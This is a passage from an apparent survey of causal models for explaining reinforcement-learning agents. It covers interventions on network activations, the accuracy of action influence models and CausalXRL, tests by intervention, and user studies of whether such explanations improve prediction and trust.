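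Chen and Liu could make a more direct check because they also had the hidden state that the model reaches when it observes the changed velocity. They compared the directions that most influenced later predictions in the patched state and in this naturally reached state. The patch brought these directions closer to those of the natural state in all three models, but the shift was tiny in one. A patch can therefore produce the right predictions while leaving the network in a somewhat different state from the one it would normally reach.

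A network may also have backup pathways. Suppose an agent brakes if either of two hidden units is active, and both become active at a red light. Switching off one unit changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the agent uses neither. Steering might lead to the opposite mistake by activating a pathway that the agent hardly uses in normal play.

The Sokoban networks have some redundancy. Bush and colleagues could read both concepts from all three layers and steer the agent through any of them. The other network still solved some levels after the memory of all 59 path channels was removed, presumably because it can partly rebuild its plan from the board at each step.

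To account for backups, a researcher can remove all the suspected copies together, or change one while holding the others at their original values to measure its direct effect. Testing both removal and steering also helps. If removing a variable does harm and setting it produces the predicted action, the results are less likely to come from a pathway the network rarely uses. Taufeeque and colleagues ran both tests on the path channels.

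The hardest problem is that one direction can carry several quantities. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian et al., 2026) shows how to separate them in LEHD, a network that plans delivery routes. To find out what LEHD uses its representation of the starting point for, the researchers replaced it with the representation of another point on the route. For example, one replacement was at a similar distance but a very different angle, and another was at a similar angle but a different distance. If only the first replacement changes the route, the network is using the angle.

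Askari and colleagues also took LEHD's second choice for the next stop and worked out the route that would follow. They steered the representations of stops two to five steps along that route, but not those of the two candidates for the next stop. They then measured whether the network's preference moved toward the second choice. One control used random directions, and another steered stops from other points on the route to check that the timing mattered. They conclude that LEHD's representations of later stops affect its next choice. LEHD learned from example solutions, not from reward. Two reward-trained networks in the same study mostly swept around the map in a fixed direction, so training by reward doesn't always produce look-ahead.

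The same doubt applies to the "never" vector in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues interpret it as a plan not to use a square. But the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied also puts negative values in its path channels at walls, so a similar vector might mean "there is a wall here". The agent would take the long route in either case. Adding the "never" vector for boxes to a square that the agent needs to walk through without pushing anything could distinguish the two meanings. If the vector means only that no box will leave the square, the agent should walk through it, but if it means a wall, the agent should go around.

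## How well causal models predict actions, next states and returns

A causal model that describes an agent correctly should also predict it. It could predict the agent's next action, the next state of the environment, or the return of an episode. The first prediction concerns the policy π(a | s) and the second concerns the transition probabilities P(s' | s, a). da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the third as

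V^π = E[ Σ_t γ^t R_t | do(A_t = π(S_t)) ],

which is the expected discounted reward when someone makes the agent follow policy π. The do(...) matters when the records come from a different policy, because they may then be confounded.

A model can do well on one of these predictions and badly on another. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to reach and open a door, and on one of them it picks up the key. A copy of the policy that gets only the key step wrong predicts 95% of the agent's actions, but it never opens the door when it acts on its own. An exact model of the environment predicts the next state after any action, but not which action the agent will take.

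Papers sometimes use a score on one prediction as evidence about another. Madumal and colleagues wanted to know whether action influence models are "faithful to the problem". Because the arrows in these models describe the environment, the natural test would be to predict the next state, but they report a score for predicting the next action.

### Predicting the action with the largest gap

To predict an action from an action influence model, the program picks the action whose equation gives the result furthest from the variable's current value. Madumal and colleagues call this rule an approximation.

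The table below applies the rule to the state in the supply-depot example. I take the 3 in that example to be the depot equation's output, and I made up the other outputs.

| Variable | Action | Current value | Fitted equation | Gap | Exact forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supply depots | build depot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| barracks | build barracks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| army size | train unit | 22 | 23 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
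| destroyed units | attack | 10 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| destroyed buildings | attack | 7 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

With the fitted equations, the largest gap is 2, so the rule correctly predicts that the agent will build a depot. The last two columns replace the equations with perfect forecasts of what each action would do. Building a depot would raise the depot count from 1 to 2, while an attack would destroy four units, so the rule now predicts an attack. If the other actions add one unit or building at a time, the rule will predict an attack in every state where attacking would destroy at least two of something, whatever the agent actually does.

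Better forecasts of the next state can therefore make action predictions worse. The rule probably works because the fitted equations give roughly a variable's usual level at that stage of the match, and an agent with fewer depots than usual often builds one. For the same reason, a high action score is not evidence that the equations forecast the next state well.

Because the rule takes the absolute value of the gap, it also predicts another depot when the agent already has more than usual. If the agent had five depots and the equation returned 3, the gap would again be 2, and the rule would predict a sixth.

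### Accuracy in six environments

Madumal and colleagues tested the rule on 100 episodes played after training. Their follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same figures next to those for its surrogate decision tree. The tree's small version has one leaf per action, and its full version splits until every leaf contains only one action. All figures are percentages.

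| Environment | Actions | Uniform guess | Linear equations | Tree equations | Neural equations | Small policy tree | Full policy tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 50.0 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 33.3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 6 | 16.7 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 25.0 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
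| BipedalWalker | 4 (continuous) | unclear | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 25.0 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The structural equations predict actions much more accurately than uniform guessing in the five environments where that comparison makes sense. It doesn't make sense for BipedalWalker, whose actions are continuous, because a guess would almost never match exactly. Neither paper defines a correct prediction for that environment, so it is unclear whether its score of 57% is good or bad.

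Uniform guessing is a weak baseline because agents usually prefer some actions, and a program that always predicts the most common one can score well without looking at the state. Neither paper reports the score of such a program. If the StarCraft II agent attacked on 90% of its steps, always predicting an attack would score 90%, and the linear equations' 94.7% would remove only about half of the remaining errors. If the agent used all four actions equally often, the same 94.7% would remove 93% of them. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one of the three actions is not to push. A good agent may rarely choose it, in which case guessing between the other two would score nearly 50%.

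The policy tree predicts 97.4% of the StarCraft II agent's actions with only three yes-or-no tests, which suggests that the agent is easy to predict. The structural equations' high score in this environment may therefore be due more to a simple policy than to the "clear causal structure" that Madumal and colleagues credit.

The small tree predicts actions better than the best structural equations, with a lead that ranges from 19 points in MountainCar to less than one in LunarLander, although it contains no arrows between features of the environment. This is expected if action prediction mainly tests how well a model copies the policy, since the tree learns from state-action pairs while the equations learn only what follows each action.

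In StarCraft II, the full tree scores 11 points lower than the small one and also scores below all three kinds of structural equation. It learned from actions stored during training, so it probably memorised exploratory moves and habits that the agent later dropped. The comparison is less secure because the original paper lists the StarCraft II agent's training algorithm as A2C and the follow-up lists it as A3C. If these were different agents, the tree's agent may have been easier to copy.

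The follow-up reports no accuracy for its recurrent network, which predicts the distal action and the expected total reward. The table covers only predictions of the next action, so it doesn't show whether the "distal" part of the explanations is right.

### CausalXRL against linear models and trees

Zhang and colleagues make the action a node in the causal graph and predict it from its parents, the features with an arrow into it. For each parent, they train a separate BART model (a sum of many small regression trees) to predict the action. They combine the predictions, giving more weight to parents with stronger arrows in the local graph for that state. Their baselines are a linear model and a decision tree that use the state features without a graph.

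| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL predicts actions less well than the decision tree in CartPole and better in the other three environments. These baselines are better than uniform guessing, because even a decision tree with no splits predicts the most common action. Zhang and colleagues say the gains are substantially larger in the more complex environments. This is true of MicroRTS-Lite, but in PongDuel the gain over the tree is 1.9 points, compared with 3.6 in the simpler LunarLander. They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions of an action that are correct with the share of its occurrences that the model correctly predicts. The MicroRTS-Lite gain over the tree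 falls from 5.7 points to 3.7 on this measure.

The test doesn't isolate what the causal graph contributes. Zhang and colleagues say that in a faithful graph, an action's parents should contain enough information to predict it. But each BART model also receives the features that the graph doesn't list as causes, so if the graph leaves out a true cause, the model still receives it and accuracy may barely drop. BART is also a stronger learner than a single tree or a linear model. A useful baseline would be one BART model with all the features and no graph. If it also scored 86% in MicroRTS-Lite, the graph would have added nothing to the accuracy.

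A correct graph can also score badly under this procedure. Suppose an agent turns left when two signals match and right when they differ, and each signal is equally likely to be on or off regardless of the other. Both signals cause the action, but each BART model uses only one of them, which isn't enough to predict whether they match. Each model therefore predicts a 50% chance of turning left, and combining the two predictions still gives 50%.

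### The filtered test set

The CausalXRL scores cover only some test states. The local graph can predict an action only if at least one arrow points to the action, so Zhang and colleagues removed the test states where none did. The method draws an arrow when it estimates with high confidence that a feature affects the action, so the remaining states are probably easier than average, at least for CausalXRL.

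To see how much this could matter, suppose 600 of 1,000 states have an arrow into the action, and the method would be right in 90% of those and 60% of the others. The filtered score is 90%, but the score on all states would be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

The paper doesn't report how many states the filter removed. If all three models were tested on the same filtered states, the comparison with the baselines is fairer than the absolute scores, but the filter still selected those states by CausalXRL's own confidence. The split between training and test data is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes from each trained agent and describe them as a "hold-out dataset for training" the local models, which could mean that they trained and tested the models on the same states.

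In LunarLander, CausalXRL scored 88.7% and action influence models scored no more than 72.1%, but this difference of less than 17 points has no clear interpretation. A decision tree predicting the lander's action scored 85.1% in the CausalXRL tests and about 73% in the tests by Madumal's group, with or without a limit on the number of leaves. Since the same kind of model differed by 12 points in the same game, the agents, features and selection of states must matter a great deal.

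Only a direct comparison on the same agent and states could settle this. Zhang and colleagues left out action influence models because the two methods explain different things. In a strategy game such as MicroRTS, one arrow between unit counts can reflect many simultaneous orders from both players, so it doesn't correspond to any single action. This is a good reason to leave them out in MicroRTS but a weaker one in CartPole and LunarLander, where one agent takes one action at a time.

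### Predicting the next state

Few papers report how well their causal models predict the next state, even though many of these models consist of environment arrows. Madumal and colleagues report no such results for their equations. Yu and colleagues call their causal world model accurate but publish no error for its predicted next states. Their 99.3% figure measures how accurately they recovered the arrows in an artificial environment.

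The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues does give figures, the correlations of 0.9997 and 0.994 between predicted and real next states in CartPole and the lunar lander. It calls this "near-perfect dynamics prediction". But when a state changes slowly, predicting no change at all also gives a correlation close to 1. Take a feature with a standard deviation of 1 that changes at each step by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its current and next values correlate at

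1 / √(1 + 0.05²) = 0.9988,

so a model that had learned nothing about the dynamics would score 0.9988. A better measure would be how much of the change from one step to the next the model predicts.

Small errors can also grow when a program feeds a model's predictions back into it. Suppose a feature grows by 10% per step, but the model predicts 12%. The prediction is 1.8% too high after one step, 9% too high after five, and nearly two and a half times the true value after 50. Accuracy on single steps is therefore weak evidence that the model can accurately explain a long causal chain or predict the return of a whole episode.

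### Returns of agents trained inside the model

Yu and colleagues tested their world model indirectly, by training agents with it. Their program collects real steps, updates the graph and the equations, and trains the policy on simulated sequences. In Build-Marine, their StarCraft II task, the published settings imply about 41,000 simulated steps for every 120 real ones, so an inaccurate model should make the policy much worse. The sequences are only 5 to 10 steps long in that task and 1 to 5 in the others, which limits how far errors can grow.

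They compared this agent with one trained without a model and with agents that used either of two dense models. One dense model was an ordinary neural network that took every feature and action as input. The other, called Full, had the same attention networks as the causal model but kept every possible arrow. The results are learning curves without a table of returns:

- In CartPole and the version of LunarLander with discrete actions, all the agents with a model learned faster than the one without.
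- In Build-Marine, the agents with a model reached higher returns.
- In LunarLander with continuous actions, the returns were similar, but learning was more stable with a model.

The causal model's curves were very close to those of the dense models in all four tasks. The advantage over training without a model therefore comes from having a model, and the causal graph has little effect on performance. Yu and colleagues wanted this result. They aimed to find out how much performance a sparse, readable model loses, and they expected a well-trained dense model to predict at least as well.

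In Build-Marine, the agent trained in a model whose graph lacks the arrow from workers to money. An agent has little reason to build workers if they earn nothing in its model, and if it builds few, the records will continue to lack evidence that workers matter, so the error could persist. The dense models led to similar returns, so the returns alone would not have revealed the missing arrow.

### Predicting the return itself

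Predicting an existing agent's return is different from training an agent to achieve a high return. A held-out test would record the model's predicted returns from new starting states, then run the agent from each one. The predictions would have to beat a simple baseline, such as the agent's average return.

Action influence models, distal explanations, CausalXRL and the causal world model all lack a published test of this kind. The distal network is trained to output an expected total reward, so testing it would take little extra work. One could also have the small policy tree play StarCraft II to see whether copying 97.4% of the agent's actions is enough to achieve the agent's return. Targeted causal reduction takes the return as its target, and its checks on the pendulum and the table-tennis robot are closer to such a test.

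da Costa Cunha and colleagues report several gains in reward from causal training methods. One of these, CausalPPO, is a version of PPO built to ignore misleading features, and they report that it closes 99.8% to 100% of a performance gap. A gain of this kind is evidence that a training method works. It doesn't test whether a causal model could have predicted the return of an ordinary agent, or which features that agent relied on.

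### Why a perfect score doesn't establish an arrow

A causal model can make perfect predictions even if its arrows are wrong. Suppose x1 and x2 are features that are each 0 or 1, and the agent copies x1 as its action. In the recorded play, x2 always equals x1. One model has an arrow from x1 to the action, and another has an arrow from x2 instead. Both predict every recorded action correctly, but the second is wrong because the agent doesn't use x2 to choose its action.

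The table shows how the two models score under different conditions, with 0 and 1 equally common.

| Test data | Arrow from x1 | Arrow from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| recorded play, x2 always equals x1 | 100% | 100% |
| recorded play, x2 equals x1 in 95% of states | 100% | 95% |
| recorded play, x2 always equals x1, but the log has x1 wrong in 10% of states | 90% | 100% |
| x2 set at random | 100% | 50% |

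The second row shows why a score like 95% is hard to interpret. The wrong model scores 95% even though the agent never uses x2. Its predictions are wrong only in the 5% of states where the features differ, and they are wrong in all of those states, so an analyst should score them separately instead of averaging over all states.

In the third row, the wrong model predicts better than the right one. This could easily happen in practice, because analysts often record the real cause only roughly. Suppose a MicroRTS agent responds to where enemy units are, but the analyst records only how many there are. Some other count that closely follows the units' positions may then predict the action best, in which case an analyst who picks the graph with the highest accuracy would pick the wrong one.

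A calculation from Yu and colleagues' proof about extra arrows explains why more data of the same kind doesn't help. They show that leaving inputs out of a well-trained model costs the average divergence between its predictions with and without them. Applied to this example, the cost of leaving out x1 when the model already has x2 is

E[ D( P(A | x1, x2) ‖ P(A | x2) ) ].

Since x1 and x2 are always equal in the records, the two distributions are identical. A model can therefore leave out the true cause without losing any accuracy, however long the records are.

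In the Build-Marine experiments, a dense model, which kept every possible causal arrow, falsely learned that supply depots depend on game time. Time predicts depots very well as long as the agent builds them on schedule, but it would mislead anyone asking what would happen if the agent stopped. The model also learned that money depends on time when the agent builds barracks. Yet agents trained with a model of the same dense design earned returns as good as those trained with the causal model.

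The four models that fit the cart's log perfectly lead to the same conclusion for next states.

### What accuracy does show

A high score on new episodes is still useful because it means that the listed features contain enough information to forecast the agent's behavior, and that the forecasts should remain good as long as the agent, its surroundings and its opponents stay the same. Someone who only wants to know whether a robot is about to turn left may not care whether the model uses the cause of the turn or a variable that reliably occurs with it.

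A low score can also show that a causal graph is missing something. Suppose a policy always takes the same action in the same state, and a graph includes only speed and position as causes of the action. If a flexible model with plenty of data still can't predict the action from speed and position, the graph is incomplete. When an agent picks actions partly at random, the score has to be judged with that randomness in mind. For example, if its policy chooses left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3 in every state, even a perfect model would predict only 70% of its actions on average.

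### Prediction under intervention

Setting x2 at random distinguishes the two models because it removes the correlation that made x2 a good predictor. The model with an arrow from x2 now matches the agent's behavior only by chance. The DeepMind experiment distinguished two maze agents in the same way, by making the floor type independent of the reward's location.

A causal model's accuracy under intervention is easy to test on a trained policy. The analyst changes one feature of a recorded state to a random value, then compares the action the causal model predicts with the action the policy takes. Repeating this for each feature gives an accuracy under intervention, which can be reported next to the ordinary accuracy. For a model of total effects, the simulator would also have to update the features that depend on the changed one. None of the accuracy scores in the two tables of results comes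 from a test like this.

The analyst must record the model's prediction before seeing the result. An analyst who refits the model after each intervention can make it match the results already seen, but then needs new interventions to test the refitted model.

Passing the test is stronger evidence for a causal arrow than ordinary accuracy is, but only for the features and values the analyst tried. If a simulator also changes an unlisted feature whenever it changes x1, the agent might be responding to that feature instead. The changed states should also be ones that could occur.

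The corresponding test for next states is to force a randomly chosen action in a recorded state and compare the predicted next state with the real one. This would expose the error in the cart model in which pushing has no effect.

Returns need more runs because they vary more. Suppose an agent's return has a standard deviation of 10 and the model predicts that starting with an extra barracks will raise the average by 2. With 200 episodes for each condition, the standard error of the difference is

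10 × √(2/200) = 1,

so the predicted effect would be only two standard errors from zero. With 800 episodes for each condition it would be four, which is still a small experiment for most simulators.

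## What the causal models are used for and whether they help people

Researchers build causal models of agents to answer "why" and "why not" questions about single actions, to show an agent's overall strategy, to find faults before deployment, and to check what the network computes. These uses depend on different causal links, so a model that is good for one use can mislead someone who needs it for another.

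### Which arrows each use depends on

A "why" question is about the agent's policy. The answer must name features the agent responds to, so the arrows from features to the action must be right. If the answer also gives a goal, the environment arrows from the action to that goal must be right too. The most likely error is to present a true fact about the game as the agent's reason. For example, a user who reads that an agent fetched the key to open the door will expect it to go back for a key it missed, but an agent that only follows its usual route won't go back.

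A "why not" answer adds a claim about what would have changed the decision. It can name a feature that matters and still be wrong, because changing that feature might lead to a third action rather than the one asked about. *D'BEAST* (2026) describes tests for this problem. It explains why a driving agent did not take an action by pointing to a group of penalised experiences in the agent's log. The researchers remove that group and check whether the agent now takes the action. They also remove the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere, which should leave the decision unchanged. Then they let the changed agent drive to see whether the new decision makes any difference on the road. One could test a causal graph similarly, by changing the feature it identifies as the reason and then changing other features instead.

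In a graph that gives an overview of strategy, arrows can reflect the environment or the policy of any player, and the user has to know whose policy an arrow reflects. Suppose red sends its Heavies to attack whenever blue has many workers, and loses them to blue's soldiers. The graph could then show an arrow from more blue workers to fewer red Heavies. A user might conclude that blue relies on its workers for defence, even though the pattern comes from red's policy.

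Users can also search recordings for an agent's strategies. ASQ-IT, the tool in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), finds video clips that match a start state, an end state and a constraint on what happens between them. In pilot studies, people typed requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which were too ambiguous for a formal search, so the designers replaced free text with menus of features. The tool needs no causal graph, but an expert has to choose the features.

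To find faults, an analyst needs policy arrows that remain correct outside training. The dangerous error is to conclude that a faulty agent is sound. For example, a graph fitted to agent A's behavior in its training mazes could show the agent following the reward, although Déletang and colleagues found that it followed the floor. Environment arrows matter less here because the analyst can use a simulator to see what the agent's actions do.

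Checking what the network computes requires a causal model with arrows between activations. An engineer who mistakes information the network only stores for information it uses could monitor something that has no effect on the agent's behavior. The studies with human participants described below concern actions, strategies, goals and failures, and don't test this use.

### Predicting a StarCraft II agent

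Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Each person watched five 15-second clips of the agent's play. Those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

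The team divided the participants evenly into four groups. One group saw only the video, and another read explanations from an existing method, relevant variable explanation, which identifies the variables an action was likely to increase. The other two groups received explanations from a causal graph, either in the abstract form described earlier or in a detailed form that included the game's atomic actions.

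| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Lead over no explanation | p-value of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| abstract causal graph | 10.90 | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| detailed causal graph | 10.20 | 1.67 | 0.097 |
| relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.43 | 0.930 |
| none | 8.53 | | |

The published differences between groups imply a mean of 10.93 for the abstract-graph group, slightly above the printed 10.90. This group also scored 1.97 points higher than the relevant-variables group (p = 0.034). The detailed-graph group's scores did not differ significantly from any other group's, so the extra detail brought no measurable benefit.

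When the team rescored the answers with no points for "I don't know", the means barely changed, which implies that people chose that option in only about seven of 960 answers. The scores therefore convert almost directly into correct predictions, about 5.5 out of 8 with the abstract graph and 4.2 with no explanation. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 4.3 points, so the true gain could be as small as a quarter of a correct prediction or as large as two.

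This is good evidence that the explanations helped, but it is less clear what people learned from them. Participants rated their StarCraft II experience at 2.0 out of 5 on average, and the graph contains rules of the game, such as barracks and depots leading to a larger army. Knowing these rules helps to predict any sensible player. The team could have separated knowledge of the agent from knowledge of the game by giving another group the same graph as a description of the game, without explanations of the agent's actions.

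Predicting the next action is also a narrow test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person could follow the individual steps and miss the larger plan. The test rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, because it would give away the answer.

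Participants rated explanations from the abstract graph as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than relevant-variable explanations. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, although their predictions did.

Madumal and colleagues expected better understanding to increase trust, but they found no significant difference in any of their four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe). They suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was a poor player, people who understood it better had no reason to trust it more.

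### Explanations that name a later action

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal's group tested distal explanations, which also name a later action that the current one makes possible. Ninety people each worked through three tasks: a StarCraft II match, a rescue mission and a building task shared with the agent. Each person had no explanations in one task, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. The pairing varied so that 30 people did each combination of task and explanation, and each person answered four questions per task. In the match and the rescue mission, they predicted the agent's next action. In the building task, they chose their own next action, which had to help the agent.

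| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal | p-value, causal against none | p-value, distal against causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | 38% | 53% | 60% | 0.056 | 0.325 |
| rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.169 | 0.221 |
| shared building | 46% | 50% | 81% | 0.537 | below 0.001 |

The paper also prints 50% for causal explanations in the match, but its test statistics fit 53%. The p-values in the table come from t-tests, but the team based its main conclusions on another test, which treats all 120 answers in a group as independent. Each person gave four of those answers, so this test makes the differences look more certain than they are. Under it, causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in the match (p = 0.019).

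Causal explanations raised accuracy in the match by 15 percentage points, about as much as in the earlier study. In the other two tasks, there is little evidence that causal explanations without a distal action helped.

Distal explanations were clearly better than causal ones only in the shared task, and the team leaves the reason for further research. That task requires a series of structures that ends in a special unit, and a distal explanation includes a later step in the series, so a plain list of the steps might have helped just as much.

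The ratings followed a similar pattern. In the shared task, distal explanations received the top mark for understanding in 42% of ratings, compared with 19% for causal explanations. In the rescue task, the figures were 35% for distal explanations and 37% for causal ones.

### Eight strategy-game experts

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL on eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. The experts looked at states from MicroRTS matches and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. In one condition, they could see the local causal graph for the state. In the other, they had no graph but could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which score how much each feature contributes to a model's output. Each expert answered different questions in the two conditions. Together they got 8 of 8 right with the graph and 4 of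 8 right without it.

The team warns that the study was too small for a statistically powered comparison and treats the result as suggestive. If each expert answered one question per condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, four such changes would still all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

The questions also suited the graph. One was how blue would respond to red's plan to build Heavies, and the options included building a barracks and then more Ranged units. A graph with a chain from blue barracks through blue Ranged units to fewer red Heavies nearly gives that answer. A correct graph should help in this way, but a wrong graph would probably have been just as persuasive.

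One expert's reaction to the loop between blue's Heavy and Ranged units shows how this could happen. The expert at first found the two negative arrows hard to understand, but accepted them as a clear and valid trade-off in production after the experimenter explained them. But a regression like CausalXRL's can produce such a loop even when no trade-off exists. In the team's sensitivity analysis, both arrows disappeared from the global graph when the team widened the interval from 95% to 99%. The expert could not have learned either fact from the local graph.

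The experts rated their trust in the local graphs at 4.38 out of 5 for confidence, 4.00 for predictability and 4.75 for reliability. The team reports no such ratings for the condition without the graphs, so these scores can't show that the graphs increased trust. The reliability question asked whether the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies, which the experts could judge only from the play they had seen.

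### Finding an agent's goal or the cause of its failure

Two studies from 2025 used tasks closer to debugging, though neither tested a causal graph. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent had, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

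| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing across all four goals only with the video. With the reward forecast, most of the improvement over chance came from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only agent with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

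People could not tell which explanations had helped them. They rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions almost as highly as that of the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When they felt very confident about an answer based on a next-action description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Towers and colleagues concede that some participants found the survey confusing and that it had only four questions per type of explanation. Their result is still a good reason to distrust studies that measure only satisfaction or confidence. They also cite a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

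*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports the more encouraging result. The researchers asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. Before each of four runs, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the robot's run. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the robot would have needed to see to choose the right action. People then picked the object and what had happened to it from lists with 16 possible combinations.

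The explanation group was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the control group. The gain was significant in all four scenarios, and people who saw the pictures took no longer and reported less mental effort.

This is a large effect on a useful task, but the design may have made the task easier than ordinary debugging. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that it would fail when something moved. The generated pictures probably resembled that layout, so comparing them with the snapshots would reveal the change. A picture of the original layout, which the control group did not get, might have worked as well. The agents also learned a world model during training, so a model-free agent would need a separate one.

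Many studies in this field are too small to detect modest benefits. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested text explanations, audio explanations and no explanation with 38 participants. For its first hypothesis, that sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.86 standard deviations, so a study of this size could easily miss a benefit half as large. For comparison, the abstract graph's advantage over no explanation in the StarCraft II study was about 0.86 standard deviations, judging by the published intervals.

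### Understanding and trust

Madumal and colleagues argue from psychology that causal explanations should be easier to understand, because people build causal models of the world and use them to think about what could have happened instead. The 240 explanations that people wrote for the group give this some support. Most referred to the agent's actions and features, but some also gave causes, even when the writer had received no explanations of the agent. If people will make up causal explanations anyway, it makes sense to give them correct ones.

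The same habit could make a wrong explanation easy to accept. One of the CausalXRL experts said directed links gave more confidence than SHAP values in predicting the agent's next moves, but a wrong link looks the same as a right one. In the coffee study, the explanation group reported significantly more trust, although the robot had failed in every run they watched. Some of them may have been rating the explanations instead of the robot, since "the tool" in the survey item "I am wary of the tool" could mean either.

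Research on other kinds of AI assistance shows why more trust is not always better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people accepted more bad advice when their trust was high, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across tasks, and rejected more good advice when it was low. Satisfaction is also an unreliable sign that an explanation helps. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that people given empty explanations were as satisfied with their agent as people given explanations they could act on, but made more errors.

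*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust directly, as the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. This share was lowest when people saw points for and against a language model's answer.

The evidence on trust in reinforcement learning agents is mixed. In the StarCraft II study, people's predictions improved but their trust did not change significantly, while in the coffee study both improved. None of these studies gave people a deliberately wrong causal graph, so there is only indirect evidence for the plausible worry that a convincing graph will raise trust in a wrong model. An easy precaution would be to show the evidence against a graph alongside it, for example by marking the arrows that disappear under a stricter threshold and listing states where its predictions failed. This would have shown the expert who accepted the production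 trade-off that both of its arrows were doubtful.
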